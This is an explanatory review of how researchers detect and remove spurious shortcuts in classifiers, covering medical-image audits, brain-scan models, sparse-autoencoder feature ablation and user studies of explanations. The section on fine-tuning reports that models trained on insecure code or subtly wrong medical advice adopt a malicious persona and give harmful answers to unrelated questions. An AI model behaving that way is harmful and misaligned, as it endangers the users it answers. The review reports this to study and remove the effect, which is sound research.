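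A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which concepts were relevant, and some of the explanations make little sense. Among the most common were "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops, and "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. CLIP is unlikely to use the concept "fairy" to recognise farmland. One likely cause of such explanations is that the researchers' erasure method removes only the parts of an activation that lie along the directions of the listed concepts. When it erases every listed concept except "fairy", the activation also keeps whatever the list does not describe, which may include most of what identifies a field.

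The translation into CLIP's space also causes errors. For VGG19, a second erasure method often changed the model's answer before it had erased anything, so the researchers did not use it on that network. VGG19's explanations also contained more irrelevant concepts than those of the other networks, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be the cause. The most common explanations were usually similar in two separate halves of the images, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a systematic error in the erasure or the translation would appear in both halves. The finding about ships and water is plausible because Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same shortcut in an older classifier, but it needs a test with edited images.

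### Skin lesions and artificial redness

Dreyer and colleagues ran such a test when they audited a melanoma classifier, a VGG-16 trained on the ISIC 2019 skin photographs. They took their valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious concepts included hair, rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, because an ordinary image-text model has learned little about them.

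The network had neurons for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Its neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and one for a measuring scale contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The labels should be treated with some caution. To test their labelling method on ImageNet classifiers, the researchers scored each label from 0 to 1 by how strongly generated pictures of the concept activated the neuron. The average was 0.45–0.75 for the ResNet50 and 0.39–0.64 for a VGG-16, depending on the list of labels. Random labels scored about 0.1 and 0.2.

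To check the audit, Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 neurons that they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. They also retrained the network after removing photographs with artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both changes improved accuracy on photographs without artefacts, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. If about a sixth of the 2,533 test photographs show melanomas, the network classified about six more of them correctly.

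The researchers then pasted rulers and plasters onto clean test photographs and gave others a reddish tint. The network with 40 neurons switched off was almost as sensitive to these changes as the original. The tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The original network was therefore sensitive to the artefacts, as the audit suggested, but the 40 neurons accounted for only a small part of that sensitivity.

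According to the audit, the network treats reddened skin as evidence for "not melanoma", so adding a red tint should help it classify harmless lesions correctly. Instead, the network classified more of them as melanomas. The tint covers the whole photograph, so it changes the colour of the lesion as well as the surrounding skin. The researchers list "red and blue color" among the valid signs of melanoma. The test shows that the network is sensitive to colour, but it doesn't confirm that the network uses reddened skin in the way the audit describes.

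### Finding the affected images

An auditor who discovers that a model relies on rulers as a shortcut also needs to know which training images contain rulers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) combines discovering shortcuts with identifying the data that contain them, using skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

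The researchers first grouped images by how the model had reached its answer. When they grouped the skin photographs by pixel heatmaps, those with rulers were scattered across all the groups, because a ruler can be anywhere in the picture. The ruler photographs formed their own group when the researchers used each neuron's contribution to the answer instead. They also grouped the neurons by what activated them, and the outliers included neurons for rulers and for hair. Grouping the neurons by how they contributed to the answer across images gave outliers that included neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint. A dermatologist would have to decide whether relying on the tint is a fault, since a blue-white veil is a recognised sign of melanoma.

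A few images from a suspicious group are enough to train a first CAV for the artefact. The program then scores every other image by how far its activation lies along the CAV. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, the program trains a new CAV on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats. Pahde and colleagues found that CAVs generally identified the affected images better than single neurons did. They also found that CAVs from late layers could detect pacemakers in chest X-rays, but those from early layers could not.

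This part of the audit is easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a photograph contains a ruler. The researchers show examples of very high-scoring images that contained a ruler or a pacemaker but that annotators had not labelled as containing one. Finding a ruler in an image does not show that the model uses it. The evidence that it does is that rulers formed a group when the researchers sorted images by the neurons' contributions to the answer. The researchers' main tests of how artefacts affect accuracy used planted artefacts, not the natural rulers and pacemakers.

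Searching only for outliers can also miss the most serious shortcuts, those the model uses all the time. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of noise to half of the ECGs from patients with one heart condition. The affected recordings formed a clear group, but not an outlying one, because relying on the noise had become one of the model's normal ways to recognise the condition. The researchers therefore recommend examining the model's typical predictions as well.

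### Two models of the brain

Rane and colleagues applied ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among listed concepts, to two models that read brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each audit used 30 concepts, including sex, blood pressure, income and scanner settings, along with the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

The first model predicts from brain scans whether a person binge drinks. An earlier study had found that this was possible in European adolescents, and Rane and colleagues tested whether it was also possible in middle-aged and older people. They compared people who reported binge drinking at least weekly with people who reported never doing so. The model was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which might suggest that drinking leaves a faint trace in the brain.

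The ICON results suggested that the model relied on sex instead. The share of variance due to sex grew from layer to layer, and at the output it was larger than that of any other concept. Once sex was accounted for, drinking behaviour explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe results were less clear, because the probes also ranked drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction highly.

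The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the sample was about 0.23. If half of the participants were men and half were binge drinkers, predicting binge drinking from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the model was.

Rane and colleagues then drew a second sample of about 6,000 people in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and trained a new model on it. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two thirds of the original advantage over guessing had disappeared. With about 1,200 people in the test set, the remaining 3.3 points are a little more than twice the standard error. They could come from a weak sign of drinking or from another correlated feature. A different type of network trained on the original sample also relied mainly on sex, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data, not the choice of network.

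The retrained model's accuracy is indirect evidence about the first model. Running the first model on people among whom sex and drinking are unrelated would have been a more direct test. If that model used only sex, its accuracy there should fall to about 50%.

The second model predicts a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers study the difference between predicted and actual age, called the brain-age gap, because a brain that looks old for its age may be a sign of disease. The gap would be much less useful if it reflected the scanner or a person's social background.

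ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to all the other listed concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probes, by contrast, gave high ranks to employment status, sex and several other concepts, many of which are correlated with age.

To settle the disagreement, Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight concepts in total, and tested them in two ways. For the first test, they drew two groups of people with the same age distribution. In one group a concept had its usual correlation with age, and in the other it had none. If the model used household income as a clue to age, for example, its error should be larger in the second group. The table gives the increase in average error.

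The second test checks whether the model's output depends on a concept in any way that age and the other seven concepts do not explain. The researchers used those eight variables to predict the model's output and, separately, the concept, then checked whether the errors of the two predictions were correlated.

| Concept | Rank, ICON | Rank, probe | Increase in error (years) | Dependence in second test |
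|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 1 | – | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 0.038 | No |
| Household income | – | 4 | 0.024 | No |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | – | 1 | Not testable | No |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, and the largest was equivalent to about 25 days. The second test found a dependence for exactly the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest, and for none of the three that only the probe had ranked highly. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold of 0.00625, with a p-value of 0.0065.

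This is good evidence that ICON's ranking was better than the probe's. However, the first test could not include the top concept from either list. The youngest group contained no retired people, so the researchers could not break the correlation between employment status and age. They had a similar problem with the date of the scan.

The unexplained 22% matters more here than it might in another model. Because the output is a single number, the 77% is roughly the squared correlation between predicted and actual age. The rest is variation that age does not account for, and this remainder is the brain-age gap after correction for age. The audit shows that the listed scanner settings and social factors contribute little to it, at least linearly, but cannot show whether it reflects disease, random error or an unlisted artefact. Blood pressure and the other listed health measures also explained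 very little, which is discouraging for using the gap as a marker of health.

### How the checks compare

The checks in these audits differ in whether they test the audited model itself and whether they use real, unaltered data.

| Check | Tests the audited model | Real, unaltered data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | No | Yes | Shows whether a feature should matter, not whether the model uses it |
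| Generated images | Yes | No | The images may differ in more than the suspect feature |
| Edited images | Yes | No | The edit may also change a relevant feature |
| New sample without the correlation | Yes | Yes | May be impossible if the correlation is very strong |
| Retraining without the correlation | No | Yes | The new model may work differently |

The best check is usually a new sample without the correlation, if an auditor can get one. But this measures only effects on accuracy, and a model could use a feature in ways that raise its error for some people and lower it for others.

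Retraining is most informative when accuracy falls. Suppose a model could diagnose pneumonia with 90% accuracy from either a hospital tag or the lungs, and the original model uses only the tag. A new model trained on data where the tag is not correlated with pneumonia could learn to use the lungs and also reach 90%. Comparing the two accuracies would not reveal that the original model relied on the tag. The binge-drinking model does not have this problem, because the retrained model found little else to use.

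Generated and edited images are most practical when the suspect feature is an object that someone can add or remove. They are most convincing when the audit predicts a specific result, including its direction. The palm trees met this standard because they affected the network with palm-tree neurons much more than the one without. The red tint had a large effect, but in the opposite direction from what the audit implied.

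## Removing a suspect feature and seeing what changes

If a model relies on a hospital tag, its errors should change once the tag can no longer influence it. Removing the tag shows how many answers depend on it, which neither a TCAV score nor a probe's accuracy can show. An auditor can remove a feature by editing the picture or text, or by ablation, which sets part of the model's internal state to zero or to its average.

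The main weakness of such tests is that the removal may also destroy information the model legitimately needs. Almost any large change to a network's activations lowers its accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model relied on the removed feature. An improvement in the cases where the feature misleads is better evidence. The tag reader from the first section was wrong about every untagged patient with pneumonia and every tagged patient without it. If it gets most of these patients right after the removal, it must have relied on the tag. The improvement has to be large, though, because a model so damaged that it guesses at random would still classify about half of these patients correctly, up from none.

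If removing a feature doesn't change the model's predictions, the model may still rely on that feature, because a second cue may be enough on its own, as with the harbour and the sea in the ship example.

### Estimating what each feature contributes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing irrelevant features from classifiers built on language models. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the language model's activations into features and estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answers. A person reads the features that contribute most and judges whether each is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant ones to zero, and the researchers can then retrain the classifier.

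A feature's contribution is its indirect effect on m, the classifier's error on a text:

indirect effect = m(feature set to 0) − m(feature unchanged)

A positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. An exact calculation requires a separate run of the model for every feature, and each SAE in the study had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from the gradient, which one backward pass through the network gives for many features at once:

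estimate = (gradient of m with respect to the feature's strength) × (0 − strength)

The gradient estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate as the feature weakens. Suppose the error is (3 − a)², where a is the feature's strength, and a is 2 on this text. The error is 1 with the feature and 9 without it, so the exact effect of removing the feature is 8. The gradient at a = 2 is −2, which gives an estimate of −2 × (0 − 2) = 4, half the exact effect.

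The researchers found that this estimate was usually good but too low in some early parts of the network. Their more accurate version averages the gradient over ten evenly spaced strengths, starting from zero. In the example, these are 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1.8. The average gradient is −4.2, which gives an estimate of 8.4, much closer to 8.

The SAEs failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the activations. SHIFT also estimates the effect of this remainder, so an auditor can see how much of the classifier's behaviour the features leave out, although she cannot interpret what the remainder represents.

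### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Methods that give more weight to counterexamples would not have helped, because the training data contained none.

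Using SHIFT, the researchers found 67 features that substantially affected the classifier's answers. For each one, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the language model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

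The table gives accuracy in percent on biographies with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "male" and "nurse" as "female", so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
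| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also show how much damage the ablation did. Because the groups are equal in size, accuracy on male professors and female nurses is profession + gender − 50, and accuracy on the other two groups is profession − gender + 50. The original classifier was right about 99% of the people who fitted the stereotype and about 25% of those who did not. After the ablation, it was right about 93% and 85% of them, respectively. Damage can explain the loss of about seven points in the first pair of groups but not the gain of about 60 points in the second, because a classifier reduced to guessing would have scored only 50% there.

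As a further test, the researchers retrained only the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses as before. If the activations had still contained an easily readable sign of gender, the classifier could have learned to use it again. Instead, its gender accuracy fell slightly, to 52.0%.

The experiment is less convincing as a test of whether people can discover an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had designed the task around gender and knew what to look for. They compared their choices with an automatic selection of the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced data, and both gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%. They take this as evidence that their judgements were highly informative. But any two selections of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely.

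### A score for removal, and larger models

Spurious Correlation Removal, part of a benchmark for SAEs called SAEBench, turns this experiment into a score. It compares the gain from ablation with the gain of an oracle, which is a classifier trained on balanced data:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle's accuracy − original accuracy)

For SHIFT without retraining, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1, or about 0.86. A score of 1 means ablation works as well as training on balanced data, and a negative score means ablation lowers accuracy. SHIFT's score would be 0.76 if it were calculated from worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy.

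The score depends on the SAE as well as the model. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features. A shortcut that has its own feature in one SAE may therefore be spread over several in another. The paper's remedy, aligned training, links the direction an SAE uses to detect a feature to the direction it uses to write the feature back into the activation. The dot product of the two directions must equal 1.

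On Pythia-160M, SAEs with aligned training scored higher on Spurious Correlation Removal than standard ones at every sparsity level. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, standard SAEs were slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and aligned ones were better above that, by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma-2-2B result is evidence against this, because an SAE with more active features is less selective.

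Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the professor-and-nurse test on larger models and compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso trains a new linear classifier directly on the SAE features of one layer by minimising

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term pushes most weights to zero. A person reads the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. The saving may matter little in practice, because these times exclude reading the features, and the two methods selected similar numbers of them (59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT). The methods also differ in that SHIFT audits an existing classifier, while CircuitLasso audits one it has built itself.

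The table gives profession accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the result of applying the Spurious Correlation Removal formula to it. Concept bottleneck probing is a simpler method that needs no SAE. It measures how similar a biography's activation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and predicts the profession from these similarities alone.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
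|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 (0.86) | 72.8 (0.13) | 77.1 (0.25) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 (0.92) | 77.5 (0.31) | 81.5 (0.43) |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 (0.69) | 90.1 (0.80) | 94.7 (0.96) |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 (1.00) | 94.2 (0.96) | 96.0 (1.01) |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 94.2 (1.04) | 95.1 (1.00) | 96.9 (1.05) |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

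SHIFT's ablation alone achieved little on the two Gemma models, apparently because it also damaged the classifier's ability to identify professions. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced gender accuracy from 79.5% to 51.6%, so the classifier had largely stopped using gender. But accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to 74%, if gender accuracy means the same as in the original study. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 4.1% to 43.7%, which is still below chance.

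Retraining the linear classifier repaired nearly all of this, so the activations must still have contained plenty of information about profession. The old classifier's weights no longer suited those activations. The bird example with the deleted water background had the same problem on a small scale, since its constant needed refitting. But an auditor who retrains the classifier is no longer measuring the original, and the retrained one may use the remaining features differently.

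Concept bottleneck probing did nearly as well on Gemma-2-9B as SHIFT with retraining, without anyone having to read features. Yin and colleagues also tried a classifier limited to a small number of SAE features, which reached 95.0%. A much simpler method than SHIFT may therefore be enough to avoid the shortcut when a person can list the relevant concepts in advance. SHIFT's advantage is that it shows which irrelevant features the classifier was using.

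### Whether single neurons would do

Marks and colleagues also tried reading and removing single neurons, which would be simpler than using SAEs because SAEs take time to train and miss part of the activation. They gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons that mattered to the biography classifier. One neuron was positive on words that began with a capital letter and negative on many other words that shared no theme they could identify.

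They also asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 SAE features with the largest effect on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the 30 neurons with the largest effect. Random features averaged 52.8, and random neurons averaged 32.6.

Some neurons are easier to interpret. In the image classifiers that Dreyer and colleagues audited, some responded to recognisable things such as palm trees and carts.

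Readability may also depend on what counts as a single unit. The neuron that responded to capital letters looks unreadable as a whole, but its positive half has a fairly clear role. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single number in an activation, including numbers that are not the output of a nonlinear function. Those numbers are less likely to have separate meanings, so their low ratings do not show that neurons in the narrower sense are unreadable.

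Even if neurons were easy to interpret, removing them might not eliminate the gender cue. When the researchers used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons that most affected gender accuracy, removing them raised profession accuracy only to 75.5% and left gender accuracy at 73.2%. Choosing neurons this way doesn't require interpreting them, so the poor result cannot be because they were hard to interpret. But 55 neurons may be too few. In a separate test on verb agreement, fewer than 100 SAE features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. A fairer comparison would remove enough neurons to eliminate the gender cue and then measure how much profession accuracy falls.

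### Removing a cue from the text

Editing the input avoids the problem of unnatural activations, because the model still processes ordinary text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers that read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels and proposes suspicious patterns, each written as a short program, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

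UNMASK next checks the classifier's errors on counter-examples, because an association in the data does not show that the classifier uses the pattern. For "never" and the label "contradiction", these are pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls 20% of them contradictions, compared with 8% of similar pairs without the word. The difference suggests reliance on "never", and the pattern passes if the difference is statistically significant. But the difference could also arise because sentences with "never" are harder to understand.

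For the patterns that pass, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the answer is still the same. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure

effect = P(suspect label for the edited text) − P(suspect label for the original text)

They count a pattern as a shortcut if the average effect is clearly negative and statistically significant.

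Of ten patterns tested on two classifiers, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, with the same results in three training runs. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. An auditor looking only at the data would probably have ranked it among the worst shortcuts.

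As a control, they tested 13 patterns of words associated with positive or negative film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of them. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But an edit that removes "excellent" while keeping the review positive must leave or add other praise, so the result shows only that BERT does not depend on particular words. It does not show that BERT uses sentiment words properly.

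The edits can also unintentionally change the correct answer, as the researchers found in six of the 100 accepted edits they audited. If a text contained several suspect patterns, the language model usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. UNMASK finds only what a short program can detect, which excludes topic and style.

Removing the same cues inside the model with LEACE, which erases a concept's direction from the activations, did more harm. On a second collection of sentence pairs, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 62.6%, but RoBERTa's only from 84.3% to 82.3%. BERT may encode the cues in directions that it also uses for the task.

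A less destructive method is to use the patterns to divide the training data into groups, then retrain the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each. For a BERT model that detects toxic online comments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

### Reading a direction from a change in weights

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset, can introduce a spurious correlation that the original model did not have. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a shortcut. The training examples all seem to come from a malicious programmer,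 so the model learns that persona along with the code.

They look for the persona in the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes the weights one unit in the persona's direction and one unit in a direction specific to its topic, such as database attacks or weak passwords. With 25 topics of four examples each, the total change is 100 units in the persona's direction and only 4 in each topic's direction. Singular value decomposition finds the strongest component of the change, which consists of a direction v that the weights read from their input and a direction u that they write to their output.

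This requires no labels, but the strongest component is the spurious one only under certain conditions. The persona has to be the same in all the examples and push harder than the task does, and the task has to be varied. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, for a large dataset, the directions u and v match the persona's own directions with an error of at most about

2M / (A√r)

Here A is the size of the persona's average push, M is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. If A is five times M and r is 16, the limit is 0.1. If the task were narrow and the persona weak, the strongest component could be the task. The researchers therefore recommend that someone who knows the domain inspect the component before removing it.

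Their removal method, GRASP, discards the first fine-tuned model and repeats the fine-tuning. At each step, it subtracts the part of the gradient g that lies along the suspect component:

new gradient = g − (uᵀgv) × uvᵀ

The model cannot easily come to rely more on the persona, but it keeps what it had already learned in that direction. Ablation removes that information too.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small chat model on friendly but subtly wrong medical advice and measured how often it gave harmful answers to general questions. They also rated from 0 to 5 how well it had learned to give the wrong medical advice.

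| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Medical task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| Ablation during use | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.6% | 2.28 |

Ablation during use gave the fewest harmful answers but did the most damage. The model properly attempted only 33% of the medical questions and refused 65 of the 800 general ones. GRASP kept the medical score unchanged and reduced harmful answers from about 20 to about 5. These counts are small, but the insecure-code experiment, which used a larger model, gave a clearer result. There, GRASP reduced harmful answers from 59.1% to 0%, while the share of insecure code the model wrote fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%.

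The method didn't work as well on a less artificial shortcut. Fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised a model's probability of giving right-leaning answers to other political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the probability rose to 0.397, so nearly half of the shift remained. Some of the political slant may have been outside the strongest component.

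### Projecting out a direction in image models

For image models, an auditor can remove an artefact with its concept activation vector (CAV). Anders and colleagues introduced a family of correction methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The simplest version replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

where v is the artefact's CAV and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. The formula moves every activation along v until it is level with z. Images with and without the artefact then look the same in that direction, and the rest of the network cannot use it to tell them apart.

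The result depends on how accurately the CAV captures the feature's direction. In the earlier X-ray example, with activations (s, t) for disease and tag, suppose the model's disease score is 2s + t. Let z be (1, 0), the average activation for sick patients without a tag. The table compares the tag's true direction, (0, 1), with the tilted CAV from the unbalanced dataset, (0.51, 0.86).

| Typical patient | Original score | After projection, true direction | After projection, tilted CAV |
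|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 3 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Sick, no tag | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy, tag | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Healthy, no tag | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

Removing the true direction stops the tag from affecting the score and leaves the difference between sick and healthy patients at 2. Removing the tilted CAV instead shrinks that difference to about 1, and the tag now lowers the score by about 0.6. The auditor would see the model's answers change after removing what she thought was only the tag, but much of the change would come from the loss of real signs of disease.

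Delzer and Bender point out that even an accurate CAV can cause damage. The projection affects every image, including those without the artefact, and every class, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be relevant to another. A newer version, Right Reason ClArC, leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty:

penalty = λ × (gradient of the class score · v)²

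The penalty trains the model to respond less to the artefact, and the auditor can apply it to selected classes only. The method usually worked better than projection in its developers' tests, but if the CAV is tilted towards legitimate features, the penalty would still discourage the model from using them.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of these two methods with three others. Two of the others do not use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group. The last method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, alters each image slightly until the model changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the model has responded to something irrelevant,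 and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, and validation data with the same correlations as the training data. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance on new data most consistently. Bender is one of its developers, so the comparison is not fully independent. The method also receives information that the others lack, because the teacher judges every altered image, which would be a lot of work if the teacher were a radiologist.

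The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender ran each method once with the true labels and once with automatic labels from spectral relevance analysis, which performed poorly on the severely imbalanced data. Correction methods depend most on the few images that break the correlation, and the validation data contained too few of them to reliably choose settings such as the strength of the penalty.

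## Whether people can use the explanations

An accurate explanation can stop people from using a bad model only if they understand what the model relies on and recognise that as a fault. Several studies have tested how well people do this.

### Reading heatmaps

In their experiment with captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw heatmaps from a single network, trained with captions that were either always correct or completely random. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of heatmap. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated separately, on a 10-point scale, how important the picture and the caption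 were to the network.

The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 300 answers, the standard error is about three percentage points, so their true accuracy may be slightly higher, but not by much. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Comparing the two kinds of heatmap would not have helped, because whenever one led workers to the correct answer, the other did not.

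Kim and colleagues did not show these workers any TCAV scores, so the experiment shows that heatmaps are hard to read, but not that TCAV scores are easier. Two numbers, one for the picture and one for the caption, are probably easier to compare than bright patches on a heatmap. But a worker might still mistake a high TCAV score for a large effect. The researchers also asked about the caption directly, so the experiment does not test whether anyone would have suspected it unprompted.

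*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes experiments with 1,150 people, reports that uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

### Rejecting a bad model

Adebayo and colleagues did show people TCAV results. Their 200 participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Participants judged models that classify dog breeds, using heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. In a control condition, they saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals.

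Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
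| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. The warning did not change the control group's rating of that model, and participants who had the TCAV scores without the warning gave it a neutral 3.

However, the warning may have made the TCAV participants stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. It lowered their median rating by one point for both the normal and the spurious model, so the gap between the two stayed at one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether this happened.

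An engineer who receives an unfamiliar model is usually in the same position as the group that received no warning. She would also have to include the tag in her list of concepts before TCAV could show that the model relies on it.

### Overlooking a repeated background

A general warning may not be enough. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged from a picture whether someone near a railway track was in danger. The researchers explained each decision by showing five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. These five pictures shared the features that the AI used and varied in the features that it ignored.

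The table gives average ratings of the AI's performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background has no bearing on the danger, so participants should have given lower ratings when it stayed the same, but on average they did not. Of the participants, 40 rated the two cases within five points of each other, 14 preferred the constant background and only 5 preferred the varied one. Yet an instruction video had told them that pictures that are too similar raise doubts about whether the AI will recognise other scenes.

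Participants preferred the constant background even when the distance from the track varied. In that case, the pictures suggested that the AI was taking a shortcut by using the background instead of the distance.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether each feature matters to safety rather than whether the AI was using it. Another possible reason is that all the photographs came from one railway testing site, so a repeated background may not have seemed suspicious. None of the participants were railway or AI experts, who might have done better. Real explanations would often be harder to read, though. For example, the pictures might show different places that all happen to be sunny.

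### How many concepts people can take in

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each explanation scored four kinds of scene using a weighted sum of the concepts in the photograph. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see, while a program updated the scores. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. Everyone worked through ten photographs.

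| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts that participants marked gave the highest score to the model's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts would give that answer, so all the errors came from participants marking concepts incorrectly. Participants who saw concept explanations scored slightly higher than those who saw examples, but with about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22–30 percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

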